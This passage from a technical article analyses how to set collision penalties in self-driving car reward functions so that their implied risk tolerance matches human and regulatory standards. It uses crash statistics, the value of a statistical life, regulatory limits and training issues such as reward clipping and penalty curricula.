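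Death rates are harder to establish. Koopman and Widen put the US rate at one death per 74 million miles and the British rate at one per 192 million. To show with 95% confidence that a fleet is no worse than the US figure, its operator would need about 222 million miles without a death, or 351 million with one. Waymo's mileage is now in that range, but the company still judges it too small for a separate result on fatal crashes. Past miles are also weak evidence about the risk of a sudden failure shared by many cars. If a faulty software update reached every car at once, crashes would no longer be independent, and the confidence interval would be far too narrow.

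These data describe how trained cars drive, so they don't show the indifference point of a reward function or of the public. But a safer alternative can change what risk people ought to accept from other cars. Once a taxi with one injury crash per 2.4 million km is available on a street, a new system with one per 430,000 km would have to be compared with that taxi as well as with human drivers.

Distances per crash are easy to misread, so Waymo recommends reporting crashes per mile. Two distances per crash are safer to compare by their ratio than by their difference, because the same gain in distance can prevent different shares of crashes. A car that improves from 250,000 to 500,000 km per crash has halved its crashes, while one that improves from 750,000 to 1,000,000 km has prevented only a quarter of them.

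### Starr's revealed preferences and Fischhoff's questions

The debate over whether to infer acceptable risk from people's behaviour or ask them about it is much older than self-driving cars. In *Social Benefit versus Technological Risk* (1969), the engineer Chauncey Starr proposed estimating acceptable risk from historical statistics. He assumed that society finds a roughly acceptable balance between a technology's dangers and benefits by trial and error. If so, the death rates of long-established activities show what balance people accept.

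Starr measured risk in deaths per hour of exposure and benefit in money, either as what people spent on an activity or as what it added to their income. He drew three conclusions from a handful of activities, including driving, flying, hunting and the use of electricity. People accept roughly 1,000 times as much risk from activities they choose, such as skiing, as from those imposed on them. Acceptable risk rises with about the cube of the benefit. The death rate from disease, about one per million hours of life, seems to serve as a yardstick for how much voluntary risk is too much.

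An ordinary reward function can't reproduce the second pattern with a single crash penalty. If the benefit per kilometre doubles and the penalty stays the same, the reward function accepts twice as many crashes per kilometre, whereas Starr's rule would allow eight times as many. But his rule compares whole activities, which differ in much besides benefit, so it is weak evidence of how much more danger one person would accept for a more valuable trip.

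Baruch Fischhoff and colleagues tested the asking approach in *How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (1978). They gave 76 members of the League of Women Voters, an American civic organisation, a list of 30 activities and technologies, from vaccinations and bicycles to handguns and nuclear power. The participants rated each item's benefits and risks to society. They also said how many times safer or riskier each item would have to be for its risk to be just acceptable.

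The participants thought most of the risks were too high. They also saw little systematic relation between an activity's present risk and its benefit, contrary to the balance Starr had assumed. But when Fischhoff and colleagues adjusted each risk to the level the participants called acceptable, the participants allowed more beneficial activities to be more dangerous. They also set stricter standards for involuntary risks, as Starr had inferred. However, they made similar distinctions according to whether a risk was familiar, controllable or well understood, so whether a risk is voluntary may not fully explain the double standard.

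The two studies disagree mainly about whether existing levels of risk show what people accept. On Starr's view, a society that has lived with a rate of road deaths for decades has accepted it. Fischhoff and colleagues object that people can only accept a risk if they know about it and have real alternatives. A commuter in a city without trains, for example, hasn't chosen driving over something safer. But asking people directly has a weakness too, because hypothetical answers have no consequences for the people who give them. Someone can call a risk unacceptable in a survey without saying what they would pay to reduce it. The surveys about self-driving cars have the same problem.

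On a single trip, a self-driving car exposes its passengers to a risk they chose and a cyclist in the next lane to a risk imposed on them. If Starr's factor of 1,000 were roughly right, a crash penalty calibrated to what passengers accept would be far too small for the people outside the car. The factor is too rough to put into a reward function, but the direction of the difference is one of the few things both studies agree on.

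### A reward in dollars

A designer who adds up a drive's time, fuel, comfort, wear and harm to people has to weight them against one another. Knox and colleagues suggest expressing them all in money, so they need no separate weights. The reward for a trip would then be its expected effect on the net profit of everyone it affects. They know of no project that has trained a driving agent this way, although researchers have used monetary rewards for stock trading and tax collection.

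Death is the hardest item to price. Governments use the value of a statistical life, the amount people pay per expected death avoided, or demand per expected death added, when each of them faces a small change in risk. Many estimates come from wages. Suppose two jobs are identical except that one kills an extra 1 in 10,000 workers a year and pays $1,160 a year more. For every 10,000 workers in the riskier job, employers pay an extra $11.6 million a year and one more worker dies on average, so the value of a statistical life is $11.6 million. Real jobs differ in many ways, so economists use regression to separate the effect of danger on wages from the effects of education, experience, industry and other factors. Other studies ask people what they would pay for a safer road or product.

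Both methods carry over problems from the evidence on behaviour and surveys. Wage studies assume that workers know how dangerous their jobs are and could take safer ones, and survey answers depend on how the questions are worded. The US Department of Transportation bases its figure on wage studies. When it revised its method in 2013, it chose $9.1 million and told analysts to also try $5.2 million and $12.9 million. That range alone makes any risk tolerance calculated from the figure vary by a factor of about 2.5.

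Knox and colleagues quote the 2020 figure of $11.6 million. If a self-driving car produces a net benefit of $1 per kilometre, apart from the danger, it breaks even at one death per 11.6 million km. The department later raised the figure in line with prices and incomes, to $13.7 million for 2024, which makes the break-even distance 13.7 million km. Koopman and Widen give a US rate of one death per 119 million km, so this reward function breaks even at nearly nine times the death rate of ordinary American driving.

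The assumed benefit of $1 matters as much as the value of a life.

| Net benefit per kilometre | Break-even distance per death, at $13.7 million |
|---|---|
| $5.00 | 2.7 million km |
| $1.00 | 13.7 million km |
| $0.25 | 55 million km |
| $0.10 | 137 million km |

If a kilometre of driving is worth ten cents, the requirement is stricter than the actual US death rate, and the average car should not be driven. The break-even value is 11.5 cents per kilometre, which is $13.7 million divided by the 119 million km driven per death. Most trips are probably worth more than that to the person making them, but the distance a robotaxi drives empty between fares may not be.

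Deaths are only part of the harm. The Department of Transportation also prices injuries as fractions of the value of a life, from 0.3% for a minor injury and 4.7% for a moderate one up to 59.3% for a critical one. With these fractions we can estimate the cost of an average collision and get a figure in the same unit as the indifference-point test. Drivers in their fifties have 315 police-reported crashes per 100 million miles, of which 1.25 are fatal and 88 cause injury. Suppose each fatal crash kills one person, each injury crash causes one minor injury, and each of the others costs $10,000 in repairs. Then:

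- fatal crashes cost 1.25 × $13.7 million = $17.1 million
- injury crashes cost 88 × $41,100 = $3.6 million
- the other crashes cost 226 × $10,000 = $2.3 million

The total is $23 million, or about $73,000 per crash. With a net benefit of $1 per kilometre, the reward function requires at least 73,000 km per collision, which is between the drunk teenager's 3,000 km and the sober teenager's 112,000 km. If the typical injury is moderate instead of minor, the average crash costs $241,000 and the requirement rises to 241,000 km. Injury severity matters more here than the range of official values for a life, yet few driving rewards record it.

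A reward of this kind would pass the test against the drunk teenager by a wide margin. It would have to be about 70,000 times as strict as LeTS-Drive's, without anyone choosing a penalty by feel. People can also inspect each of its assumptions. Someone who thinks $1 per kilometre is too generous can change it and see the effect, which is harder with a bare penalty of −10.

Measuring reward in money has its own limits. The value of a statistical life applies only to small changes in risk. A worker who accepts $1,370 for an extra 1 in 10,000 risk of death hasn't agreed to die for $13.7 million. This matters less for a car on a normal trip, where the chance of death is tiny, than for one choosing between two likely collisions. The value also rises with income, so a company that based it on local wages would build cars that accept more deaths in poorer countries. Finally, a total in dollars ignores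 who benefits and who is harmed, because a dollar of a passenger's time offsets a dollar of a pedestrian's risk.

### Limits that regulators have written down

The Health and Safety Executive, Britain's regulator for safety at work, has published unusually explicit limits. Its *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001) suggests that workers should face a yearly risk of death of at most 1 in 1,000, and that an industry should impose a risk of at most 1 in 10,000 on members of the public. It treats a risk below 1 in a million a year as broadly acceptable. Between the upper limits and that level, whoever creates the risk must reduce it until further measures would cost grossly more than the added safety is worth.

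These limits don't govern road traffic, but we can convert them to risk per kilometre. For a passenger who travels 10,000 km a year, 1 in 10,000 means one death per 100 million km, which is close to the actual US rate, and 1 in a million means one per 10 billion km. Because the limits apply to each person's total risk, a passenger who travels 20,000 km a year would need a car that is twice as safe per kilometre, the unit used in the test. Most cars would fall in the middle zone, where the rule sets no fixed level and the acceptable risk again depends on what safety costs.

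German policy instead uses human drivers as the standard. In 2017 an ethics commission for the transport ministry concluded that the state shouldn't license automated vehicles unless they are expected to cause less harm than human drivers, which it called a positive balance of risks. According to Koopman and Widen, the German car industry has since made positive risk balance its main guide to acceptable safety. The standard is easy to turn into a number once someone has chosen which human drivers to use. The average is one death per 119 million km in the US and one per 309 million km in Britain. The choice can change the number severalfold, as the differences between roads and cities show. A regulator might also exclude drunk drivers, which would make the standard stricter.

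Koopman regards positive risk balance as only the first of several conditions. He would also require, for example, that the car obey traffic rules unless there is a good reason not to, avoid crashes that a competent professional driver would avoid, and shift no extra risk onto an identifiable group. He wants each condition met separately, so that a good score on one can't make up for a failure on another. A weighted sum allows such trade-offs, so a reward function could at best approximate his standard, for the same reason that it can't express a cap on the crash rate.

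Many safety standards use another phrase, the absence of unreasonable risk, and no indifference point can be derived from a standard like that. US recalls work in a similar way. A regulator identifies a specific defect, and the manufacturer fixes it. Koopman points out that this puts no limit on the overall crash rate, so the most dangerous model on the road still counts as safe enough if its crashes show no pattern that a recall could fix. Waymo uses the absence of unreasonable risk as the goal of its safety case, the structured argument it makes before it releases new software. It says that its crash statistics are not meant to establish what level of safety is enough.

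Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the government to publish safety principles under which authorised vehicles will be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. In 2025 the government announced that the full scheme would start in the second half of 2027, with pilots of driverless taxis from spring 2026. The Act's standard is higher than that of the average driver, who is sometimes tired, drunk or looking at a phone. But nobody records how many kilometres people drive carefully and competently. Waymo has the same difficulty with a benchmark it uses in simulation, an unimpaired driver who is watching the danger. It can model how such a driver would respond to a given conflict, but it can't calculate their crash rate without knowing how far they drive.

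UN Regulation 157, which covers automated lane-keeping, specifies that kind of driver in numbers. The system must not cause any collision that is reasonably foreseeable and preventable. For a car that cuts in front, the regulation's guidance describes a human driver who takes 0.4 seconds to perceive the risk and another 0.75 seconds to start braking, and who then brakes at up to 0.774 g. At 60 km/h, this driver covers 19 m before the brakes take hold and 18 m while stopping, so a collision is preventable if an obstacle appears 45 m ahead but not if it appears 30 m ahead. The rule classifies individual collisions as preventable or not, and doesn't set an acceptable crash rate. Drafts of a broader regulation, which the UN forum that writes vehicle regulations scheduled for a vote in June 2026, also refer to a competent and careful driver.

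The European Union comes closest to giving a usable number. Its Regulation 2022/1426, on fully automated vehicles, leaves manufacturers to define their own acceptance criteria, but in a note it gives one death per 10 million hours of operation as an indication, based on European accident data. Manufacturers may use another measure if they can show that it leaves no unreasonable risk. Because the suggested rate is per hour, it allows more deaths per kilometre at lower speeds. It equals one death per 500 million km at an average of 50 km/h and one per 250 million km at 25 km/h, a realistic average in a busy city.

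| Standard | How it is stated | Kilometres per death |
|---|---|---|
| British regulator, limit for the public | 1 in 10,000 per person per year | 100 million, at 10,000 km a year |
| British regulator, broadly acceptable | 1 in a million per person per year | 10 billion, at 10,000 km a year |
| Positive risk balance | Less harm than human drivers cause | 119 million (US average) or 309 million (British average) |
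| EU Regulation 2022/1426, indicative | 1 per 10 million hours | 500 million, at 50 km/h |
| Automated Vehicles Act 2024 | At least as safe as careful and competent drivers | None without data on such drivers |
| UN Regulation 157 | No foreseeable and preventable collisions | None |
| Absence of unreasonable risk | No unreasonable hazard remains | None |

Every figure in the last column is stricter than the 13.7 million km per death that follows from a net benefit of $1 per kilometre. The dollar calculation gives the risk at which a trip is barely worth making, while most of the official standards test whether a new kind of driver is as good as the existing ones. A car could easily be worth using even if it is worse than the driver it replaces.

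## Choosing a target and making the comparison

Figures for the risk people accept differ by a factor of ten or more, partly because they come from different people. A designer therefore has to decide whose tolerance to use as the target, and then check that the human figure and the reward function's indifference point refer to the same event on the same kind of trip.

### Whose tolerance counts

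A passenger gets the benefit of a trip along with some of its risk, while a pedestrian on the route gets some of the risk and hardly any benefit. The car's maker earns money from each kilometre and pays for crashes in repairs, lawsuits and lost sales. Knox and colleagues list further stakeholders, such as cyclists, nearby residents and regulators, and note that the weight given to each may vary with the vehicle and the region. They suggest using several reward functions for different settings, or one that takes the setting as an input.

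Suppose we could measure three parties' gains and losses on a common scale of utility. Dividing a party's loss per collision by its gain per kilometre gives the number of kilometres per collision at which that party breaks even.

| Party | Gain per km | Loss per collision | Limit, km per collision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passenger | 2.00 | 40,000 | 20,000 |
| Maker | 0.25 | 50,000 | 200,000 |
| Pedestrian | 0.05 | 100,000 | 2,000,000 |

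Four ways of settling on one limit give four answers:

- Average utility: the gains add up to 2.30 per kilometre and the losses to 190,000 per collision, so the group breaks even at 83,000 km.
- Median: the middle limit is 200,000 km.
- A regulator's decision: a regulator might require the average human driver's record, which is one police-reported crash per 396,000 km.
- Strictest party: the pedestrian's limit is 2,000,000 km.

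A car that crashes once every 300,000 km is acceptable by both average utility and the median, but this regulator and the pedestrian would not accept it.

Average utility has the strongest theoretical support. The economist John Harsanyi proved in 1955 that if each person and the group all satisfy the expected-utility axioms, and the group is indifferent whenever everyone in it is, then the group's utility is a weighted sum of the individual utilities. But the proof doesn't determine the weights, and there is no agreed way to compare one person's loss with another's. A large gain for passengers can also outweigh a pedestrian's injury under this rule. Averaging the limits themselves isn't a good alternative, because the result depends on the unit. The three limits average 740,000 km per collision, but averaging them as collisions per kilometre gives one collision per 54,000 km.

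The median needs no common scale. If each party likes a limit less the further it is from their own, the median would win a majority vote against any other limit. The pedestrian would also gain nothing by exaggerating, since demanding 20 million km wouldn't change the result. For the same reason, the median ignores how much each party has at stake. It also depends on who votes. With three such passengers, one maker and one pedestrian, the median would drop to 20,000 km.

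Following the strictest party ensures that nobody bears more risk than they accept. But a pedestrian who gains nothing from the cars accepts no risk from them, however small, so one such person could keep every car off the road, including those with human drivers. A regulator can avoid that deadlock and consider people the surveys missed. Relying on a regulator assumes that it has the authority to decide for everyone and isn't too close to the industry, and it still has to weigh the same gains and losses.

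*Toward a Harmonized Approach* (2025), a paper on safety arguments for automated vehicles, proposes separate acceptance criteria for different stakeholders. It points out that a car's choice of speed trades physical safety against mobility for all road users, so the acceptable risk of injury depends on how much mobility society would give up.

People who agree on how bad each outcome is may still disagree about the target. Thoma, in *Risk Imposition by Artificial Agents*, considers whether an artificial agent should stand in for its individual user or for the designers and regulators who control many agents. In one example, a self-driving car approaches a person stumbling at the roadside. It has a 0.3% chance of killing that person if it stays in its lane, and a 0.1% chance of killing two people in another car if it changes lanes. Thoma thinks many drivers would stay in lane to rule out killing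 two people, and that this choice is neither irrational nor immoral. But over a million such encounters, staying in lane would kill about 3,000 people and changing lanes about 2,000. Thoma argues that someone responsible for all the cars should therefore want each of them to be risk-neutral.

A person's answer to a standard gamble includes any personal dislike of gambling. Thoma argues that a designer acting for individual users should keep that dislike in the target, while one acting for a regulator should take it out. Taking it out makes a better total across the fleet nearly certain only if the outcomes are largely independent, which a shared software fault would undermine. Thoma sees difficulties with both views. For example, it seems unfair to hold users responsible for a choice that makes sense only across a whole fleet.

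### Why a lower average may not be enough

Koopman argues that no single measure of average harm, such as total deaths, can define acceptable safety. He imagines that self-driving cars replace every human driver in the US overnight. Road deaths fall from about 40,000 a year to 10,000, but every victim is a child in a marked school crosswalk, hit by a speeding car that has just run a red light. Koopman stresses that he doesn't expect this to happen, but he thinks that if it did, the public would react to the 10,000 dead children and not to the 30,000 lives saved.

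It is persuasive partly because the deaths are so preventable, since engineers would know exactly what to fix. Koopman's second example is harder to dismiss. In it, robotaxi passengers never die, but pedestrian deaths triple from their 2022 level of 7,522 to about 22,600, still well below today's total for all traffic deaths. *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) puts US traffic at about 3.2 trillion miles a year. At that mileage, the distance per death rises from 129 million to 228 million km, while the distance per pedestrian death falls from 685 million to 228 million km. A reward function with the same penalty for every death would favour the change.

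Real data can leave the same question open. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), the insurers' study that found 68% fewer crashes for Waymo, also breaks the results down by type of crash. For crashes involving cyclists, Waymo's rate was 1.19 times the human rate, with a 95% interval from 0.38 to 3.69. There were only three such crashes, so the study can't show whether cyclists were safer with Waymo than with human drivers.

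Koopman sets four conditions in addition to a good average, no transfer of risk, careful driving and obedience to traffic rules. The car must have no unresolved defect of the kind that leads to a recall, must not behave in ways that could lose a human driver their licence, and must meet the industry's safety standards. It must also not make the transport system as a whole more dangerous, measured by harm per person instead of per kilometre. Cheap robotaxis could do so by adding traffic or drawing passengers away from safer buses and trains. If they crashed 20% less per kilometre but increased the total distance driven by 30%, crashes would rise by 4%.

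Koopman calls this approach "satisficing", a term borrowed from the economist Herbert Simon. Once a car passes every threshold, nobody needs to wait for it to do better. A designer can apply part of this approach to the indifference-point test by calculating kilometres per pedestrian injury and per passenger injury separately and setting a target for each. Conditions such as stopping at red lights need separate tests.

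### The cost of delay

Each extra condition takes time to meet, and human drivers keep killing people in the meantime. Kalra and Groves made this argument in their 2017 forecast, which examined 500 scenarios. RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) describes two of them. In the first, self-driving cars go on sale in 2020, when they are 10% safer than the average driver. They become about 90% safer by 2035, account for 80% of US miles after 40 years, and save 1.1 million lives by 2070. In the second, regulators keep the cars off the market until 2040, when they are nearly perfect. They account for 80% of miles after 30 years but save only 580,000 lives by 2070. An early start saved more lives in the long term in every scenario.

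Faster learning probably accounts for little of the difference between these two scenarios. In the second scenario, nearly perfect cars arrive only five years after the early cars become 90% safer, but by then the early cars have been replacing human drivers for two decades. A condition that delayed release by one year would cause far fewer deaths than one that delayed it by 20. Users of the RAND model supply their own assumptions about how quickly people will adopt the cars and how quickly the cars will improve, and the model calculates the resulting deaths.

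Kalra acknowledges that a backlash against one crash could halt the industry and might lead to the most deaths of all, so the best policy is probably somewhere between the two extremes. This has already happened to individual companies. Teoh and colleagues note that a fatal crash in 2018 was enough to shut down Uber's programme, and a later crash in which a car dragged a pedestrian was enough to shut down Cruise's. The MIT Press Reader's *Who's Afraid of Driverless Cars?* adds that cars only slightly safer than average would have many crashes, and asks who would buy one when most drivers think they drive better than average.

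Koopman and Widen object that early release can put today's road users at risk for the sake of later ones, who may never benefit. This objection is strong against releasing cars that are more dangerous than human drivers. It is weaker against releasing Kalra and Groves's cars, which are 10% safer than human drivers from the start, though some groups could still be worse off. Schneier, in *AI vs. Human Drivers*, quotes a critic who thinks regulators would have halted a drug trial with as many deaths as the road trials have had. But deaths in a trial should be compared with deaths under the existing treatment, which here is human driving.

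For cars with a good record, the harm from delay can now be estimated from real driving. Waymo estimated that its fleet, then driving over 4 million miles a week, was preventing about one serious-injury crash every eight days. By that estimate, keeping the fleet off the road for a year would have meant about 46 more such crashes. That is a reason not to hold back a proven system over a minor condition, but it isn't evidence that a new company's cars are safe. The two sides also disagree less than they seem to. Koopman too rejects waiting for perfection, and he accepts that meeting his conditions might save slightly fewer lives at first.

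### Matching the two sides

Once there is a target, the comparison has five steps:

1. Match the event: any contact, a police-reported crash, an injury or a death.
2. Match the exposure: the roads, weather and trip length.
3. Match the benefit of the trip and the safe default.
4. State both the reward function's tolerance and the human target as ranges.
5. Call a failure only if the reward function's whole range is laxer than the human range, and a pass only if it is wholly stricter. If the ranges overlap, the result is undecided.

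Comparing different kinds of event can reverse a result. Waymo reported 372 contacts involving its driverless cars over about 50 million miles, but Teoh and colleagues judged that a reasonable person might have reported only 64 of them to the police. Waymo's rate is 83% higher than human drivers' rate of police-reported crashes if all 372 contacts are counted, and 68% lower if only the 64 are. In the same study, the human rate also varies with severity, from one police-reported crash per 396,000 km to one injury crash per 1.1 million km and one fatal crash per 73 million km.

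Statistics may also count either crashes or the vehicles in them. *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* gives a national rate of 2.1 police-reported crashes per million miles, about half the 4.06 in Teoh and colleagues' study. One reason is that a collision between two cars counts once in the first figure and twice in the second. A reward function penalises a car for each collision it is in, so it should be compared with a count of vehicles.

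Even a measure of severity that seems objective can mislead. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* found 791 crashes after which only the driverless car needed a tow, and 159 after which the other vehicle did. Companies tow a robotaxi that can't resume driving itself, even if the damage is slight. Treating every tow as a sign of severity made backing crashes look ten times as common, relative to other crashes, among driverless cars as among human drivers. When the study counted only tows of the other vehicle, no backing crashes remained. It also found that about half of the driverless cars in crashes were empty, which explained roughly 42% of the gap in how often crashes caused injuries.

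Location matters almost as much. Excluding motorways, human drivers had 2.40 police-reported crashes per million miles in San Francisco and 4.63 in Phoenix. Small samples add more uncertainty. Waymo's rate in Austin was 3% above the human rate, but that figure comes from two crashes, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from an eighth of the human rate to nearly four times it.

*Where ADS Crashes Differ* is also a model for the last step. It reports a difference between driverless and human crashes only if it holds under every definition of a reportable crash. Two differences met that standard. Driverless cars had relatively few crashes in which one vehicle turned across another's path, and relatively few that involved no other vehicle.

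### From a reward function to a verdict

LeTS-Drive's reward function was the strictest in the original survey. On its 40 m trips, about 25 arrivals offset one crash, so it accepts up to one collision per 1.02 km. That figure rests on two uncertain assumptions, a two-minute time limit and a crash at walking pace. With a four-minute limit it falls to 0.4 km, and with a one-minute limit it rises to 3.2 km. For a crash at 50 km/h, the same two limits give 37 km and 271 km respectively. The time limit has to be realistic, because as it approaches 31 seconds, the reward for waiting approaches the reward for arriving and the result grows without bound. Crashes at walking pace and at 50 km/h are different events that need different human targets, so these four figures don't form a single range.

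For the bump, the dollar figures in the previous section give a lax target. If a trip is worth a generous $5 per kilometre and an average police-reported crash costs $73,000, the trip breaks even at one such crash per 14,600 km. Waymo's cars had 5.8 contacts for each police-reportable one. If the same ratio holds for human drivers, the break-even rate is one contact per 2,500 km. For a strict target, we can require a car five times as safe as drivers in their sixties, who have one police-reported crash per 668,000 km. That is one crash per 3.34 million km or, with the same adjustment, one contact per 580,000 km.

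For the crash at 50 km/h, the lax target is 129,000 km, based on valuing the harm as only a moderate injury, at $644,000. The strict target is 37.5 million km, five times the distance people drive per serious-injury crash.

| | Bump at walking pace | Crash at 50 km/h |
|---|---|---|
| Reward function's limit, km per collision | 0.4 to 3.2 | 37 to 271 |
| Human target, km per collision | 2,500 to 580,000 | 129,000 to 37.5 million |
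| Smallest gap between the ranges | about 780 times | about 480 times |

The reward function fails on both events. The exposures still match poorly, because LeTS-Drive drives through crowds and the human figures come from ordinary roads. But even if people would accept ten times as many collisions in a crowd as on ordinary roads, both gaps would remain.

A rough target is good enough because the gap between it and the reward function's limit is far larger than their combined uncertainty. For the bump, the reward function's limit is within a factor of 2.8 of 1.2 km, and the human target is within a factor of 15 of 38,000 km. The ranges would overlap only if those middle values differed by less than a factor of 42 (2.8 × 15), but they differ by a factor of about 33,000.

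Suppose another reward function accepts one police-reported crash per 150,000 km, and the target is the human average of one per 396,000 km, a difference of a factor of 2.6. Using human data from San Francisco instead of Phoenix changes the human figure by a factor of 1.9, and counting crashes instead of vehicles changes it by about the same factor again. Together, these two choices could account for the whole gap, so the comparison is inconclusive. To settle it, the designer would need local data on the same event or a stricter reward function.

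### When a person would drive instead

Leaving a self-driving car parked, which the test treats as the safe default, doesn't remove the risk if the passenger then drives the same route. Suppose a trip is worth r per kilometre and a collision subtracts C, whoever is driving. Compared with staying at home, the car is worth using if it drives more than C/r kilometres per collision. Compared with a person who has one collision per H kilometres, it is worth using if it drives more than H kilometres per collision, because the trip is worth the same either way.

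| Value of the trip | Limit compared with staying at home | Limit compared with an average driver |
|---|---|---|
| $1 per km | 73,000 km | 396,000 km |
| $0.10 per km | 730,000 km | 396,000 km |

If a self-driving car crashes once per 500,000 km, staying at home would be better than using it for the ten-cent trip. But a passenger who would make the trip anyway will drive themselves at a higher risk if the car refuses. This applies Kalra and Groves's argument to a single trip.

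Usually some trips replace human driving and others are new. If m is the share that a person would otherwise drive, the tolerated number of collisions per kilometre is a weighted average of the two limits:

(1 − m) × r/C + m/H

If trips are worth $1 per kilometre and m is one half, the limit is one collision per 123,000 km. The limit should be stricter if some passengers would otherwise have taken a bus, which is safer than driving.

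Parking isn't always safe either. Koopman lists robotaxis that stopped in traffic and blocked emergency vehicles, or blocked intersections during a power cut. Stopping partway through a trip therefore needs its own return, which may be much lower than the return for never leaving the garage.

A human driver isn't a neutral baseline either. In *Selling AI*, Bailey and Erickson (2019) argue that claims about the lives self-driving cars could save draw attention away from other approaches to traffic safety. If a city could halve its road deaths by lowering speed limits, a self-driving car that only matched today's drivers would look much less impressive.

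The human-driver baseline suits a decision about whether to release a trained car, but it can't reveal a weak collision penalty. Because r and C drop out of that comparison, the limit is H whether the reward function deducts 1 or a million for a crash. Parking is therefore still the better default for testing the reward function itself, because the penalty has to outweigh the reward for driving only when parking is the baseline.

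## Giving a reward function the intended risk tolerance

If a reward function accepts too much risk, a designer can choose a target indifference point and solve for the collision penalty that produces it. The penalty is easy to calculate but often very large, and training an agent with it is much harder.

### Solving for the collision penalty

Suppose trips are 10 km long, arriving returns 1 and staying parked returns 0. The target is one police-reported crash per 800,000 km, about half the human rate in the insurers' study. Setting Knox and colleagues' formula for kilometres per collision equal to the target gives

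(p / (1 − p) + 0.5) × 10 = 800,000

so p / (1 − p) is 79,999.5. A crash has to lose 79,999.5 times as much as an arrival gains, which means that a trip ending in a crash must return about −80,000. The indifference point is then p = 0.9999875, or one crash in 80,000 trips.

For other returns, with a target of K kilometres per collision and trips of L kilometres, the formula is

G(crash) = G(parked) − (K/L − 0.5) × (G(arriving) − G(parked))

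If the car earns 0.1 per kilometre instead of 1 on arrival, the shortcut still gives a penalty of 0.1 × 800,000 = 80,000, but that penalty now works for trips of any length.

Recent rewards are much less strict than this. In *CorrectionPlanner* (2026), a drive scores 1 for full progress without a collision, −1 for a collision, and 0 for no progress, which gives p = 0.5. To meet the target on 10 km trips, the collision penalty would have to be 80,000 times as large.

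A designer with separate targets for different kinds of crash can solve for one penalty per kind, but a weighted sum can't enforce the targets separately because the penalties add up. Suppose serious crashes have their own target of one per 37.5 million km. With a reward of 0.1 per kilometre, the penalty for a serious crash is 3.75 million. A car exactly at both limits earns 0.1 per kilometre but loses 0.1 to ordinary crashes and another 0.1 to serious ones, so it scores worse than a parked car. Halving both penalties would make that car score the same as a parked one, but the reward function would then also accept a car with no serious crashes and twice the permitted number of ordinary ones.

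### What a large penalty does to training

A car that crashes on one trip in 160,000 is twice as safe as the target. Its average return is 0.5, so it should rank above a parked car. But a batch of 1,000 trips has a 99.4% chance of containing no crash, in which case the average return is 1. With one crash, the average is −79. The return of a single trip has a standard deviation of about 200, so estimating the average with a standard error of 0.1 takes 4 million trips, or 40 million km of simulated driving.

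A large penalty also makes it harder for the agent to learn a value function, its prediction of future return from each state. *Closing the Planning-Learning Loop with Application to Autonomous Driving* (2021) uses LeTS-Drive's collision penalty, which is 36,500 at the car's top speed of 6 m/s. The predicted values change drastically near a collision. To make them easier to learn, the system trains one value function for collisions and another for efficient, smooth driving, then combines the two without changing the reward function or p.

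Some training software clips every reward to a fixed range, such as −1 to 1, to keep learning stable, which can remove most of the penalty without any warning. Knox lists clipping among the pitfalls of reward design and gives the example of −1,000,000 for a collision and 1 for reaching the destination. In the 10 km example, clipping turns −80,000 into −1 and leaves the reward for arriving at 1. The indifference point falls to 0.5, and the limit drops from 800,000 km per collision to 15 km. The designer's code still contains −80,000, so someone who tested only that code would miss the change.

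Dividing every reward by 80,000 would avoid the clipping and preserve p, but the reward for an arrival would then be only 0.0000125, which a learning algorithm could easily fail to distinguish from noise. Knox advises designers to consider how the algorithm modifies the reward. For this test, that means recalculating p from the rewards the learner receives after any clipping or rescaling.

### Will the car refuse to move?

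Knox and colleagues discuss an objection to requiring strict penalties, which is that they may keep a car from learning to drive. A car drives badly early in training. If the collision penalty is large enough, the algorithm may correctly learn that its current policy isn't safe enough to drive, and converge on staying parked. The car then gets no more driving practice, so it never improves. In the 10 km example, a car that crashes on one trip in 100 has an average return of −799, and its crash rate would have to fall by a factor of 800 before driving had the same average return as parking.

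*Adaptive Curriculum Learning With Successor Features for Imbalanced Compositional Reward Functions* (2024) reports that algorithms generally struggle when the parts of a reward differ greatly in scale, and that agents may avoid unsafe outcomes by not acting at all. It proposes a curriculum (a planned sequence of easier training tasks) and reports that agents trained this way learned to take every part of the reward into account.

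To get around the problem, Knox and colleagues suggest either starting with a policy that already drives reasonably well or starting with a small collision penalty and raising it to its true value as the car improves. They argue that the true penalty is part of the task's definition, so it shouldn't depend on how well the car currently drives. The smaller penalties are a training aid, and they stop affecting which policy is best once the penalty reaches its true value.

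A good starting policy may not be enough by itself. In the 10 km example, an average human driver, with one police-reported crash per 396,000 km, would have an average return of about −1 per trip, because the target is twice as strict as that driver's record. A car that had learned to imitate people perfectly would still score higher by staying parked, so it would need a gradual penalty too.

The crash rate determines how fast the penalty can grow. If a share q of trips ends in a crash, driving beats parking as long as the penalty is below (1 − q)/q. That limit is 1 when half of all trips end in a crash, 99 at one crash in 100 trips, and 9,999 at one in 10,000. A schedule based only on training time could raise the penalty faster than a slow learner improves.

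Several driving projects increase penalties gradually during training. In *MILER*, Steinecker, Trescher and colleagues (2026) increased the penalties for collisions, unsafe speeds and jerky driving over the first 2% of training, so that the agent wouldn't settle on standing still. Two real vehicles then drove a total of 17.3 km on a test track without human intervention, at up to 33.6 km/h. These drives show that an agent trained this way can learn to move, but not that it would have stayed still if the full penalties had applied from the start. They also can't establish a low crash rate, since 17.3 km without a failure is statistically compatible with one failure every 6 km.

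*Heterogeneous Self-Play for Realistic Highway Traffic Simulation* (2026) comes closer to what Knox and colleagues describe. During training, it increases the penalties for collisions and leaving the road and reduces the reward for progress to zero. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning for Complex Reward Functions* (2025) trains first on a simpler subset of the reward terms, then on all of them.

These projects make the reply plausible but don't prove it. Knox and colleagues left it to future work to show that an agent can learn from a reward function that passes their first three checks. Nobody appears to have published a direct test, which would set the final penalty from a human risk level, then compare agents that train under the full penalty from the start with agents whose penalty grows to that level.

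Other ways to get a car moving can permanently change its reward function's risk tolerance. *CORAL* (2026), a system for urban driving, deducts reward while the car is idle. If a parked car lost 1 for idling in the 10 km example, arriving would earn 2 more than parking, and the limit would fall from 800,000 to 400,000 km per collision. CORAL also increases the reward for reaching the goal at each stage of training, which raises the risk tolerance further unless the crash penalty grows as well.

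Cornelisse and colleagues also describe the option of removing a car from the simulation without penalty when it collides. The car loses only the chance to reach its goal, so its value function can't become too pessimistic. But if the reward comes only at the goal, crashing and staying parked both return 0, so p is 0.

### Capping the collision rate directly

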